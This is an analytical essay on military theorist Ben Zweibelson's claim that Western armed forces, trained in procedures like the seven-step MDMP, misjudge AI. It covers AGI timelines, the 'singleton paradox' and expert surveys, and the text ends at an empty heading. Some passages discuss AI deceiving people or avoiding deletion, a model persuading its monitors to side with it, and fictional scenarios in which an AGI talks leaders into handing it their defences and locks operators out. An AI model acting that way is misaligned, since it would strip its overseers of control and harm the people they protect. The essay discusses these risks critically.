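# Ben Zweibelson on whether military institutions are ready for artificial intelligence

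## Ben Zweibelson and how Western militaries plan

Ben Zweibelson is an American military theorist who argues that Western armed forces are poorly prepared for advanced artificial intelligence, mainly because of how their officers are used to thinking. In Zweibelson's account, officers learn approved procedures for turning problems into plans, and when a new technology arrives, they ask what it can do for those procedures. They seldom ask whether it might change war so much that the procedures are no longer useful. Much of the criticism is aimed at a planning method that US Army staff officers learn early and use for the rest of their careers, so readers need to know how that method works to judge the criticism.

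### Career and writings

Zweibelson served for 22 years, according to Helion & Company's author page, *Ben Zweibelson*, and retired from the US Army as an infantry officer after several deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan. He was then the lead design educator for US Special Operations Command from 2015 to 2022, working as a full-time contractor through its Joint Special Operations University, according to his biography in *Beyond the Pale* (Air University Press, 2023). Military design is a family of methods for checking whether planners have framed a problem correctly before anyone plans a solution. Jackson (2025), in *Military Design Thinking*, dates the discipline to the late 1990s.

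In February 2022 Zweibelson became director of the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, which runs American military operations in space. Business of Government's profile, *Ben Zweibelson, PhD, Director, SIG, U.S. Space Command* (2024), gives that date and lists a doctorate in philosophy from Lancaster University and, unusually for an infantryman, a first degree in graphic design. The author's note to the article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (12 February 2026) still lists the Space Command post. Zweibelson's writing is not official policy. He told the Strategy Meets Reality Podcast that it is separate from his government job and "kind of my passion".

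Much of Zweibelson's audience is at war colleges, which prepare officers for senior rank. *Lecture Series Unpacked* (2025), a set of annotated slides, lists the US Marine Corps' war college, the National Defense University in Washington, and staff colleges in Toronto and Canberra among the places where Zweibelson has given the same lecture on design. The slides discuss ontology (what exists) and epistemology (how people come to know it), and Zweibelson reports "tons of guff" from critics who say the average officer doesn't need such words.

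The writings that matter most here are these:

- *The Singleton Paradox* (2023) and its companion, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, ran back to back in the Journal of Advanced Military Studies. They deal with what AI might do to human command, up to a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order.
- *Understanding the Military Design Movement* (2023) grew out of the doctoral thesis and tells the history of design in several armed forces.
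- *Beyond the Pale*, from the same year, criticises the planning methods of NATO militaries and offers substitutes.
- "War Becoming Phantasmal" (2024) describes conflict that people cannot detect or understand, aimed at a society's shared sense of reality.
- *Reconceptualizing War* (2025) compares rival philosophies of war, Western, Marxist and apocalyptic among them.
- *Strong Artificial Intelligence* proposes a new philosophy of war for the arrival of machines that outthink people.

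Zweibelson's memoir, *Bad War Stories* (2025), mixes experience with fictionalised elements. It is relevant to the argument because much of it concerns bureaucracy. Helion Talks' *Bad War Stories* highlights an episode in which soldiers bury a shipping container to satisfy the institution. Another book, *On Technology & War*, was due from Helion in October 2026.

### Doctrine, staffs, and ends, ways and means

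Doctrine is the officially approved body of principles and procedures by which a military trains, plans and fights. It helps strangers work together. A captain who joins an unfamiliar headquarters halfway through an exercise already knows what a warning order contains and who writes it, because everyone there learned from the same manuals. But a new idea has to become fairly respectable before it gets into a manual. In *Beyond the Pale*, Zweibelson accepts this delay. He thinks doctrine should come last, after the experiments and the arguments, and complains that militaries too often start with it.

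A staff is the group of officers who prepare a commander's decisions and see them carried out. A US Army brigade has staff sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and communications, and specialists in fields such as artillery and engineering. The staff collects the facts, works out the options, checks that there is enough fuel for each, and writes the orders once the commander has decided. Most of this work is reading, estimating and drafting.

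Commander and staff both reason in terms of ends, ways and means. Ends are the results they want, ways are the courses of action that might achieve them, and means are the troops, equipment, money and time on hand. Suppose a brigade is ordered to seize a river crossing by Thursday so that the division behind it can cross. The end is a usable crossing in friendly hands. One way is to feint at the bridge and cross by boat three miles upstream. The means are three battalions, some boats, a bridging company and artillery. If the means cannot support the way, the staff must find more means, choose another way or ask for a smaller end, and the commander accepts any remaining gap as risk.

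The scheme works from platoon to grand strategy, which explains much of its appeal. It also assumes that people choose the ends and that the means have no ends of their own, an assumption so ordinary that officers have had little reason to state it. In the 2026 article, Zweibelson tests this assumption against nuclear weapons, which, for all their destructive power, do only what their designers built them to do. A sufficiently capable AI might choose to pursue some other purpose. A planner who had listed it under "means", with the boats and the bridging company, would then have misclassified it.

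### The seven steps

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is the US Army's seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. The other American services and NATO use much the same process. Each step yields a product and rests on an assumption that the staff does not question.

1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the headquarters above, or the commander sees one coming. The staff gathers maps and current reports, works out how much time it has, and sends subordinate units a first warning order so that they can begin to prepare. By a common rule of thumb the headquarters keeps a third of the available time for itself and leaves the rest to them. Everybody takes it as given that there is a mission and that the people above have chosen a sensible one.

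2. Mission analysis. The staff combs the order for tasks, both those it spells out and those it implies (nobody mentioned clearing the near bank, but the boats need it clear). The intelligence section studies the ground, the weather and what the enemy is likely to do. Out of this come a statement of the problem, a one-sentence mission statement, the commander's intent and the criteria for judging plans later on. Where facts are missing the staff writes down assumptions and carries on. It does examine the problem here, then, but inside the purpose that the higher headquarters has already set.

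3. Course of action development. Planners draw up several ways to do the job, each with a sketch and a short written statement. Every option has to be feasible, acceptable in its cost, suited to the mission, complete, and truly different from the others. The mission statement and the picture of the enemy from the previous step now count as settled.

4. Course of action analysis. This is the war game. The staff plays each option through in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, with an officer, usually from intelligence, speaking for the enemy. The result is a set of corrected plans, a timetable that ties the units' movements together, and a list of the moments at which the commander will have to decide something. For the game to be worth playing, the enemy must behave roughly as that officer imagines, and actions must have effects that the players can trace.

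5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the surviving options against its criteria, often in a table with weights, and recommends one. The method presumes that speed, casualties and simplicity can go on a common scale, and that criteria chosen in step two are still the right ones.

6. Course of action approval. The commander hears a briefing and picks an option, alters one, or rejects the lot and sends the staff back to work. A revised statement of intent and a last warning order follow. That a human being makes this decision, understands it and answers for it goes without saying.

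7. Orders production. The staff writes the full order in five standard paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal), adds annexes, issues it and checks that the subordinate commanders have understood. Battalions then start their own planning from it. The order takes for granted readers who can grasp an intention and act on it when the details go wrong.

Most of these assumptions are reasonable for a river crossing, and a staff that reexamined them all would take too long to plan. But each step builds on the one before, so if the staff misunderstands the problem on the first morning, the mistake can go unnoticed through a careful war game and scoring table and lead to a well-written order to do the wrong thing. A commander may go back and start again, but time pressure strongly discourages it.

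Zweibelson objects less to any one step of the method than to its hold on the people who use it. The preface to *Beyond the Pale* draws on a decade of teaching, by Zweibelson's estimate, tens of thousands of military professionals. Those least willing to consider new theory had absorbed methods such as the MDMP so deeply that the methods had become part of their identity as fighters. Zweibelson traces this to "technical rationalism", the belief that professional problems are well defined and can be solved with scientific technique, and to a "Newtonian style" of thought that treats war as a predictable mechanism. Paton, reviewing the book in *Land Power Library* for the Australian Army, takes its question to be whether the way Western militaries think and plan is contributing to their failures.

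According to the preface, officers reply that the existing methods have a pretty good track record and that nobody has proved the new ones would do better. Zweibelson attributes this reply to institutional self-preservation. He may well be right, but explaining why people resist a change does not show that the change would help. The request for a comparison is fair whatever the officers' motives.

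### Narrow AI and AGI

How much of this matters for AI depends on the kind of AI. Narrow AI matches or beats people only at specific tasks. *The Singleton Paradox* gives examples such as software that searches thousands of images in seconds for one face, and systems that trace an incoming mortar round back to its launch point so that friendly guns can return fire almost at once. Such systems can be brittle. Zweibelson writes that changing a single simple rule would have knocked Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, out of the contest, at least until its programmers adjusted the code.

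Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Zweibelson also calls strong AI, is AI that matches or outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. The definition does not limit it to jobs that a staff has assigned.

Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are hard to classify as either narrow or general AI because one model can do many specific tasks, such as drafting an order, translating a captured letter and writing code. In February 2026 Zweibelson still counted them as narrow because they could speed up a doctoral student's work but could not produce a dissertation to compete with a human one. He predicted that AGI would follow quickly once a system could do that. AI has come much closer to that standard in the months since, most visibly in mathematics.

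Zweibelson uses "AGI" loosely, and this affects the argument. The 2026 article defines it as an intellect that *greatly* exceeds human ability in every relevant domain, which is Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a more demanding concept. The article later separates the two and suggests that the step from one to the other might take less than a year. The distinction hardly matters to a defence ministry if the step is that short, but it matters a great deal if the step takes twenty years, because a machine only as able as a good major could work in the plans section while the seven steps stayed in place. Zweibelson's timetable has also shortened considerably, from a superintelligent singleton "decades if not centuries away" in 2023 to AGI within a decade or less in 2026.

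### The question in dispute

Narrow AI fits into the MDMP fairly easily. A program can pull the tasks out of a higher headquarters' order, suggest a fourth course of action when the planners can think of only three, or play the enemy through more turns than a tired intelligence officer could. The commander still approves the plan. Marine Corps University Press (2023) published Zweibelson's paired articles in an issue of the Journal of Advanced Military Studies that also included an article by Alessandro Nalin, a lieutenant colonel in the Italian Army, and Paolo Tripodi on responsibility in an "AI-based" version of the process. In the journal's autumn issue two years later, Marine Corps University Press (2025) published an article by another Italian officer, Major Vincenzo Gallitelli, on an "AI-enabled" version.

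Zweibelson, by contrast, expects AGI to bring the "wholesale replacement" of the military force as people now understand it, a phrase he borrows from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the 2026 article, he predicts that virtually everything known about modern warfare will have lost its relevance in the 2030s or, at the latest, the 2040s. On that view, a headquarters that used AI to get through the seven steps in an hour would only be speeding up a process that no longer mattered. The dispute is over whether staffs can absorb AI into methods like the MDMP or whether AI makes those methods obsolete. The answer depends largely on how long staffs can give AI a task and expect it to do only that task.

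## Why Zweibelson says military institutions misjudge AI

Zweibelson's argument has two parts, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first is about organisations, and most of it does not depend on AI. Zweibelson argues that officers misjudge AI because they misjudge anything new, and that they do so because of how their institutions define problems. The second part is about AI itself, which Zweibelson expects to become the first weapon that is no longer a tool.

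### How procedures shape problems

In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson takes the term "machine bureaucracy" from the management theorist Henry Mintzberg. Such an organisation runs on standard procedures, and its members simplify whatever they meet to fit them. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and the people of the nearest town have turned against it for reasons nobody at headquarters understands. The staff has established ways to report enemy strength, terrain and weather, so someone will probably record the town as an obstacle. The planners will then route the convoys around it, and the plan will leave out the reasons for the hostility.

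Technical rationalism, a term from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, explains why the staff might not notice the loss. It treats problems as well defined from the start. Zweibelson quotes the scholar Elizabeth Kinsella, who points out that practitioners have to define problems themselves, often with little help from their professional schooling. Officers who overlook that step tend to blame a failed plan on poor technique and seek better sensors or faster computers. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) gives the example of General William Westmoreland, who predicted during the Vietnam War that computers and data links would find enemy forces almost instantly and that the first shot would nearly always kill.

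The organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas uses the phrase "Newtonian style" for a way of thinking in which the future looks like more of the past. Newton's laws describe bodies in a frictionless vacuum, which is close enough to the real world for many purposes. Tsoukas finds two assumptions in this style: that the things under study behave so as to optimise certain quantities, and that an observer can separate causes from their historical context and use them to predict. If both hold, whoever can explain the last war can forecast the next. In *War Becoming Phantasmal*, Zweibelson (2024) finds this style throughout Western doctrine. Planners speak of an enemy's "centre of gravity", a term borrowed from physics without its mathematics. They also divide war into three levels (strategic, operational and tactical), each of which takes its goals from the one above.

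The objection to this comes from complexity science, the study of systems whose many parts interact. In such systems, new properties and needs emerge that nobody could have predicted from the parts. Zweibelson's example is steam power, which led people to invent time zones, something nobody could have predicted by working on boilers. He says the word "emergence" does not appear in the US Army's main manuals on operations and on planning, which together total more than 680 pages.

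The same habits limit attempts at reform. Zweibelson writes that commanders constantly call for innovation but expect it to proceed like planning, without changing the institution's doctrine or identity. Military institutions therefore adopt new ideas piecemeal. Officers pick up words such as "complex" and "nonlinear" without the theory that gave them meaning. They adopt AI in the same way, as a faster means of doing what the staff already does.

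Zweibelson also counts 165 uses of "problem" in the 2020 edition of *Joint Publication 5-0*, the American armed forces' shared planning manual, whose writers pair the word with "solution". This is weak evidence, because any planning manual will mention problems, and a writer who wants planners to question the problem before solving it will use the word as often as one who doesn't. The absence of "emergence" is slightly stronger evidence, though a manual could discuss surprise and adaptation in other words.

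### Cavalry, battleships and an air-defence computer

The rest of Zweibelson's evidence is historical. He writes that the US Army was still arguing for horse cavalry over tanks in 1939, a month before German armour entered Poland. (*War Becoming Phantasmal* gives the date as 1938.) Between the world wars, American naval officers resisted the idea that aircraft carriers would replace battleships. In both cases the new machines existed, and Zweibelson argues that beliefs and loyalties decided how fast each service adopted them.

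Zweibelson chose these examples because the forces in them were late adopters. The German army that overran Poland also had a general staff, manuals and a steep hierarchy. The US Navy had seven fleet carriers when it entered the war in December 1941, and it had bought and practised with carriers while many of its admirals were defending the battleship. To show that bureaucratic habits cause misjudgement, Zweibelson would have to compare early and late adopters and find that the difference lay in how they thought. The resisters were also sometimes right. Zweibelson's heroes include Giulio Douhet and Billy Mitchell, early advocates of air power whom their own services court-martialled, and he grants in an endnote that many of their ideas proved wrong.

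*Whale Songs* contains a better example for the argument, though Zweibelson mentions it for another purpose. In 1958 the United States launched SAGE, a computer network that took in radar reports and helped direct the defence against Soviet bombers. By the time engineers completed it in 1963, Soviet intercontinental missiles had made defence against bombers largely irrelevant. The planners had readily accepted computers but applied them to the threat they already knew, which is much closer to what Zweibelson fears for AI than a cavalryman's attachment to horses.

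### A weapon that could choose its own ends

Zweibelson remarks that a cruise missile cannot decide to study poetry or join an antiwar protest. He expects that AGI could develop goals its makers never considered, and that they might be unable to follow its reasoning or even notice that its goals had changed.

In the 2026 article, Zweibelson supports this by contrasting the machines engineers build with the AI models developers grow through training. If a car's brakes fail, engineers can find the broken part. If the AI driving the car makes a fatal decision, they cannot point to the code responsible, because training produces billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody can isolate. This opacity is real, but it doesn't show that AGI would stop being a tool, since today's narrow systems are opaque in the same way and Zweibelson still counts them as tools. AGI would stop being a tool if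 it formed and pursued purposes of its own, and opacity only makes it harder for people to tell whether that has happened. Systems that deceive people or try to avoid deletion would be more direct evidence. Zweibelson says in an endnote that there are "countless examples" of such behaviour but cites none there.

### From in the loop to under it

Zweibelson describes the loss of control as a change in people's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of deciding and acting. A single air-defence battery can illustrate the full range of positions.

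- **In the loop:** the computer tracks an incoming rocket, and an operator decides whether to fire.
- **On the loop:** the battery fires at rockets by itself, but it stops and waits for an operator if it detects something as large as an aircraft.
- **Behind the loop:** the attack comes from hypersonic missiles or a swarm of drones, too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Operators set the rules beforehand and find out afterwards what the battery did.
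- **Under the loop:** a machine decides what the country defends and against whom. The operators live with the result, like everyone else.

Others usually call the third position "out of the loop". Zweibelson's term, "behind", fits people who still try to supervise before and after the fight. Speed pushes armed forces toward less human control, and so does rivalry, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

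Speed and rivalry explain how people could end up behind the loop, but not how they could end up under it. A battery that fires without approval is still defending what its owners told it to defend. People end up under the loop only if they also give up or lose the choice of goals. Years of delegating smaller decisions might make that easier, but it is a separate step, and in Zweibelson's account only a superintelligent machine or a drastically enhanced human completes it.

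### The singleton paradox

Bostrom's definition of a singleton would cover a world government as well as a machine, provided the government could solve every major problem of global coordination. Zweibelson thinks human rulers have never managed this because they are not intelligent enough, but that a superintelligent AI might be.

This would put governments in a position Zweibelson calls the "singleton paradox". Each has a reason to build such a machine before its rivals do, because the first one may well prevent any others from being built. But the government that wins the race loses control along with everyone else. Nuclear deterrence might fail too, since it has depended on leaders who, despite their differences, share a human outlook on survival. By 2026 Zweibelson had added the danger that a nuclear power about to lose the race might strike first. And if the machine did bring peace,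 people might never learn whether it was protecting them or keeping them captive, just as, in his comparison, ants in a zoo cannot tell that they are not in the wild.

In 2023 Zweibelson wrote that nobody can predict what lies beyond the "event horizon" at which a superintelligence takes over, but in 2026 he wrote that an AGI in Berkeley "will move to eliminate" an emerging rival in Beijing "at all costs". If the first claim is right, he has no basis for the second. The first is more careful, and it gives planners possibilities to consider instead of a forecast.

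### A war that nobody notices

Phantasmal war is the least familiar of Zweibelson's ideas. In one of his examples, two armed spacecraft from rival countries pass behind the Moon, out of contact with Earth, and only debris comes out the other side. Zweibelson asks whether this was a war if their computers fought without orders. In a more extreme version, the losers never learn that anyone attacked them. An AI carries out millions of small deceptions to swing an election, slow an economy or set citizens against each other, and its real target is their ability to agree on what is true.

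Zweibelson ties this to nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s, nuclear powers have accepted limited defeats rather than risk escalation, so their rivals look for ways to win without provoking it. He expects the change to begin where space, cyberspace and special forces operations overlap.

Some of this does not require AGI. In 2024 Zweibelson cited a fake recording of the US president telling voters not to bother with a primary election. *Whale Songs* describes a case that involved little technology. For years the Taliban tried to influence Afghan soldiers and police through phone calls, text messages and personal visits, and in 2021 resistance collapsed faster than Western advisers had expected. An opponent evidently does not need advanced technology to defeat an army this way, though in Afghanistan everyone could see afterwards what had happened.

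Nobody could ever show that an undetectable war was not happening, so the idea in its pure form is of no use to an intelligence officer. But one scenario in the 2026 article suggests a way around this problem. Zweibelson imagines that 80 percent of Taiwan's citizens suddenly no longer want to resist China, and that the other 20 percent seem to be those who do not use certain social media devices or have little access to a computer. Analysts could look for a similar gap in attitudes between heavy users and everyone else, and a defence ministry could start collecting the data now.

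### From "decades away" to 2027

In *Whale Songs*, Zweibelson still considered general AI "decades away, if ever possible", but he gave a rough timetable. People would move from on the loop to behind it between 2040 and 2080, and a superintelligence might put them under it between 2075 and 2100, although he allowed that the worst could be several centuries off. In May 2024 he predicted that the shift to phantasmal war would come in the twenty-first century. By February 2026 he put the critical window at 2027–30 and had narrowed his hedge to "a decade or two".

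Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the facts change, and language models improved enormously in those three years. Zweibelson's diagnosis of military thinking stayed the same, so it evidently never depended on the forecast date, but the urgency does. His case for urgency conflicts with his own premises. He faults officers for extending the past into the future, yet he answers sceptics by saying that people are "ill-equipped to think in exponential terms", and the 2026 article reproduces a drawing by the blogger Tim Urban of a stick figure at the foot of a curve that is about to shoot upwards. An exponential curve also extends the past into the future. Zweibelson further classes the arrival of superintelligence as "strong emergence", which nobody can predict even in principle, according to the theory he cites, so nobody can date it to 2027–30.

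A more concrete sign that AGI was near, in Zweibelson's view, would be a machine-written doctoral dissertation that could compete with human ones. AI has come closest to that standard in mathematics, but mathematics offers the well-formed problems that technical rationalists like best. People can state these problems precisely in advance, and a computer can check the proofs. A dissertation on strategy needs an author who can find the question, and no program can verify an estimate of what an enemy general will do next month. If Zweibelson is right that the problems of war are seldom well-formed, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon a machine will master war.

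### What the expert survey found

Zweibelson took the dates in his 2023 timetable from a survey of experts, and in the 2026 article he uses the same kind of evidence to show how opinion has moved. He writes that sceptics, whom he calls "boomers", dominated until recently, and cites a 2014 survey in which 41 percent of experts said AI would "never" simulate every aspect of human intelligence. He adds that one expert in three believed in an outcome that harms or eliminates humanity. He misreads both figures, which he credits to Müller and Bostrom (2016), who questioned four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

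The 41 percent comes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 50 of the 123 people who voted chose "never". Müller and Bostrom include it in a review of earlier polls, but it is not a result of their own survey. They asked their respondents by what year they saw a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only seven people, or 4.1 percent, answered "never" for the 50 percent mark, and 16.5 percent did so for the 90 percent mark. The questions are not equivalent, since simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, but their survey still found far less outright disbelief than Zweibelson reports.

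"One in three" is an average probability, but Zweibelson treats it as a share of the experts. Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 13 percent to "on balance bad" and 18 percent to "extremely bad", a total of 31 percent. The figure would be the same if every respondent had put the chance of a bad outcome at 31 percent, even though all of them would then have thought a bad outcome unlikely. Highly cited AI researchers gave the two bad outcomes 21 percent on average, compared with 36 percent among people who had attended conferences on AGI. Of the 170 responses (from 549 invitations), 115 came from groups recruited at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted.

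Zweibelson could have made better use of the survey, because the median respondent saw an even chance of such a machine by 2040. But the median respondent also gave only a 10 percent chance that machines far better than people would follow within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. The 2026 article, drawing on Aschenbrenner, suggests this step might take less than a year. Later polls pointed to a slower arrival. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers newly contacted in 2019 saw an even chance by 2060, close to the 2058 found in a 2016 poll. Both polls predate ChatGPT, and neither indicated how fast AI would advance afterward. Müller and Bostrom themselves warn that predictions tend to put AI about 25 years away, whenever they are made. Polls like these are therefore poor evidence for Zweibelson's old timetable or against his new one.

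### What Zweibelson concedes

Zweibelson concedes much of this. In the 2026 article he admits that a shortage of training data or some other bottleneck might stop progress short of AGI, and he offers sceptical officers a compromise, "some fusion" of existing military theory with techno-eschatology, his proposed philosophy of war. In the 2024 account, phantasmal war adds to the older kinds of war rather than replacing them. Most importantly, he accepted in 2023 that practical debates about AI and human–machine teams "are necessary for today's current conflicts", and asked only that militaries also make room for the fantastic.

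That was easy to accept in 2023, when Zweibelson expected people to keep making most battlefield decisions for another decade or two, leaving plenty of time for practical work to produce results. On the 2026 timetable, a staff that spends three years fitting AI into its planning process may finish just as that process stops mattering. Zweibelson does not say how a headquarters planning an operation for next month should divide its time between the two debates.

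## The changes Zweibelson recommends, and the record of military design

Zweibelson wants officers to learn military design and armed forces to debate and study possibilities well beyond the next budget. In the 2026 article he also urges Western governments to reach AGI before China does. He made these proposals at different times, and a reader could accept any one and reject the others. Only design has been around long enough to have a record, which is mixed.

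### Teaching officers to question the problem

In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson complains that complexity theory reaches only select audiences at a few advanced military schools. He says the usual defence is that clear and simple ideas serve a large force better than dense ones. He also wants officers to study rival theories of war. Western manuals quote both Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who saw war as an instrument of politics, and Sun Tzu, who thought the best general wins without a battle. In the 2026 article, Zweibelson objects that the military has never worked out how far the two disagree. He wants militaries to ask why they treat their favourite theories as beyond question, though he does not claim that the neglected ones are better.

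Design is the practical side of this education. Zweibelson defines it in his 2017 slides, *The Military Design Movement*, as "creating what is needed but does not yet exist". It has no fixed procedure. Elsewhere, Zweibelson (2017) calls it a container for blends of theories and methods that seem incompatible. In a discussion on Small Wars Journal, he compared ordinary planning to a chess game in which the planner focuses entirely on the pieces on the board. A designer would also consider the opponent and ask why the two are playing chess.

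Military design grew out of systemic operational design (SOD), a method that does have steps. Shimon Naveh, an Israeli brigadier general, led its development in the 1990s. Przybyło (2023), in *Systemic Operational Design*, describes it as seven linked discussions. The team begins by deciding what belongs to the situation and writing down how it understands its orders. It then studies the rival's goals, values and view of the world. In the next two discussions, the team considers whether its own side's command structure and supplies suit the problem. The team frames an operation only after these discussions. It then chooses effects that exploit tensions on the rival's side and gives each effect a shape that planners can turn into tasks. At any point, the team can go back and start from a different picture of the situation.

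Military design is unusual in its use of reflexive questioning, which means examining the assumptions that shape how one's own organisation sees a problem, as well as the problem itself. A design team may challenge the purpose that a staff using the military decision-making process (MDMP) accepts from the headquarters above. Zweibelson cites the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who wrote of "dissolving" a problem by redesigning the system so that the problem no longer arises.

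### An illustration: drones over a base

The following example is hypothetical and not Zweibelson's. Swarms of cheap drones attack a forward base every night. An officer has to approve each interceptor launch, and some drones get through in the meantime. Higher headquarters orders the staff to protect the base.

The staff uses the MDMP to compare adding launchers, improving the radar, and adopting AI software that ranks the targets so that the officer can approve a launch in four seconds instead of twenty. It recommends the software, which is a reasonable choice and would probably save lives that week.

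A design team would start by asking what the attacker gains from the raids. In Marine Corps University Press' *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* (2025), Major John Bolen of the US Army describes how Azerbaijan opened its 2020 war with Armenia. It flew remotely piloted biplanes to provoke Armenian air defences into engaging, then destroyed the batteries that had revealed their positions. By Bolen's account, Armenia lost half its air defences in fifteen minutes. If the nightly swarms have the same purpose, quicker interception may help the enemy.

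The team would then examine its own side. Perhaps the base exists to refuel helicopters that now fly from somewhere else. Perhaps the crew could run the battery from fifty miles away. The officer's approval may be meant to protect friendly aircraft, in which case it serves no purpose on nights when none are flying. Or it may be meant to make somebody answerable for mistakes, in which case four seconds is too short for it to be more than a formality. The team might end up proposing to replace the base with small, scattered fuel sites and leave decoys behind.

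The example makes design look good because its facts suit the method. A sharp intelligence officer might spot the decoy trick in an ordinary war game. The drones will come tonight whether or not the team has finished thinking. A base staff can seldom close its own base, so the team would have to send its best question up to a headquarters that may not welcome it.

### Ideas before equipment

Zweibelson proposes that armed forces think seriously about possibilities that may not arrive within the next election or procurement cycle, or even the next decade or two. He relies chiefly on an August 1993 memo by Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for studying long-term military competition. Marshall wrote that the most important contest was the intellectual one of finding the best new ways of operating and reorganising around them. He thought a lead in concepts and organisation "may be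 far more enduring than any advantages in technology".

History gives this some support. Bolen notes that theorists between the world wars worked out how to use massed tanks and aircraft, often before anyone had built machines good enough to prove them right. But Marshall was writing about technologies that already existed or would exist within about ten years, and he treated them as tools that organisations should be able to exploit fully. An officer who spent next year working out how to reorganise a staff around today's language models would be following Marshall closely. Marshall's memo does not support Zweibelson's further claim that machines will acquire ends of their own.

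Zweibelson has helped to run the kind of debate he asks for. He wrote the introduction to the same Marine Corps University Press issue, which included both Gallitelli's defence of Clausewitz and a proposal for teams of AI agents that would transform how commanders plan campaigns. He wrote that planning methods and doctrine would have to change, but that defending institutional norms was also "a valid and necessary area for debate". His own proposal in *The Singleton Paradox* names no office to do the research and no existing work that should give way to it.

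### Boomers, doomers and groomers

The introduction was more generous to traditionalists than the article Zweibelson published a few months later, which sorts opinion on AI into three "tribes". Boomers think that progress will level off or that people will stay in control whatever happens. Doomers expect catastrophe, either because a hostile regime gets AGI first or because AGI itself turns against humanity. Groomers think that nobody can stop AGI but that careful management could make it a source of immense prosperity. Zweibelson says in an endnote that he chose the names to be provocative.

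Zweibelson counts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares among the doomers. They argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. He classes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a groomer.

Each label groups together people whose differences matter to a defence ministry. Boomers include people who think AGI will never arrive and people who think it will arrive and obey us, though these views call for different preparations. A general who wants to speed up because China might get there first could be a doomer, as could one who wants everybody to stop. Zweibelson fits none of the tribes neatly. He agrees with the doomers that haste could be fatal, takes several policies from Amodei, and ends by allowing that all or none of the tribes may be right.

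### Techno-eschatology

Eschatology is the study of last things, such as the end of the world. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied game theory and conflict, applied the word to war in a 1968 introduction to Clausewitz's *On War*. In Clausewitz's philosophy, states go to war again and again for political ends. Rapoport contrasted this with an "eschatological" philosophy in which history leads to one last war. Some religious believers expect Armageddon, and Marxists expected a world revolution. Techno-eschatology gives AGI the same role. Its arrival may bring a final conflict that ends war as people know it, perhaps because a machine then governs everyone or because nobody is left to fight.

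The believers Rapoport describes are certain that a final battle must come and that a better world will follow. Zweibelson also envisions a final battle, but he is not sure that it must come or that a better world would follow, and he thinks the victor may perish along with the loser.

Another of Rapoport's categories, the "global cataclysmic" philosophy, fits this danger better. In *Whale Songs*, Zweibelson described it as the view that all war harms humanity and should be prevented, and he applied it to "neo-Luddites", who reject technologies they think could destroy the world. If AGI might destroy whoever builds it, it looks more like a shared disaster than a last battle that one side can win. Prevention would then be the natural policy, but the 2026 article mostly recommends reaching AGI first.

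### A lead of one to two years

The policies themselves are fairly conventional:

- Western governments should restrict exports of advanced chips and use sanctions to slow China and Russia.
- AI laboratories should guard their work much better against theft, and the United States should keep critical AI infrastructure on its own territory.
- The United States should aim to reach AGI one to two years before China, a margin Zweibelson takes from Aschenbrenner. He thinks three to six months may be too short, and that anything beyond a couple of years adds nothing.
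- Some international body, perhaps under the United Nations, should set and enforce rules. Zweibelson expects it to reduce the risks only partially, because authoritarian states may not comply.

These measures do not require a new philosophy of war. A planner trained on Clausewitz would also deny a rival chips and secure the laboratories. Most of the measures control people. To control the AI itself, Zweibelson repeats Aschenbrenner's idea of using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, but warns that a clever model may persuade its monitors to side with it.

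He has become more hopeful about international control of AI. In 2023 he pointed to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 as a possible model, but called an alliance to prevent a singleton the "most far-fetched" outcome, partly because AI is digital and gives off no radiation for inspectors to detect. In 2026 he suggested that large server farms, advanced chips, heavy power use and groups of specialists may be visible enough to make enforcement possible, at least for now.

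Zweibelson urges the West to win the AI race but also warns that the winner may lose control. A lead is supposed to reconcile the two, since a country that is two years ahead has time to slow down and test what it has built. That requires the country to slow down and the testing to work. If people cannot tell when an AGI's goals have changed, as Zweibelson expects, the extra two years will help only if researchers use them to invent something better than human monitoring. A long lead also gives a losing nuclear power more time to launch the first strike he fears.

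The fictional scenarios that open and close Zweibelson's 2026 article both end badly. In the first, an American company announces AGI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027. The American system persuades the country's leaders to give it control of their defences in May 2030. Within hours the two systems have destroyed each other, and the survivors are living as people did in the seventeenth century. In the second, leaders of 27 nations promise that only humans will control a new defence network, and a week later the operators find they are locked out.

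Chip controls and laboratory security make sense whether one fears China or AI itself, because they can slow a rival without hurrying the leader. Zweibelson's call to win does not make sense if one fears AI, because each side would treat the other's hurry as a reason to cut corners. He describes this pressure well, but his call adds to it.

### Which links to AI are Zweibelson's own

In the 2026 article, Zweibelson asks readers to consider which tribe they belong to, a small exercise in reflexive questioning, and says people must challenge their habits of thought about tools and users. He does not set out a programme of design education or say what a war college should teach.

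The 2023 articles come closer, drawing on Naveh, Ackoff and Schön to explain why militaries misjudge AI. Zweibelson's 2025 introduction adds that AI will force changes in how staffs make decisions. He makes these links himself, but the claim that officers trained in design would judge AI better is an inference from them, as is the drone example above. The inference is natural, but it depends on whether design training improves judgement at all.

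### Naveh's method in Israel

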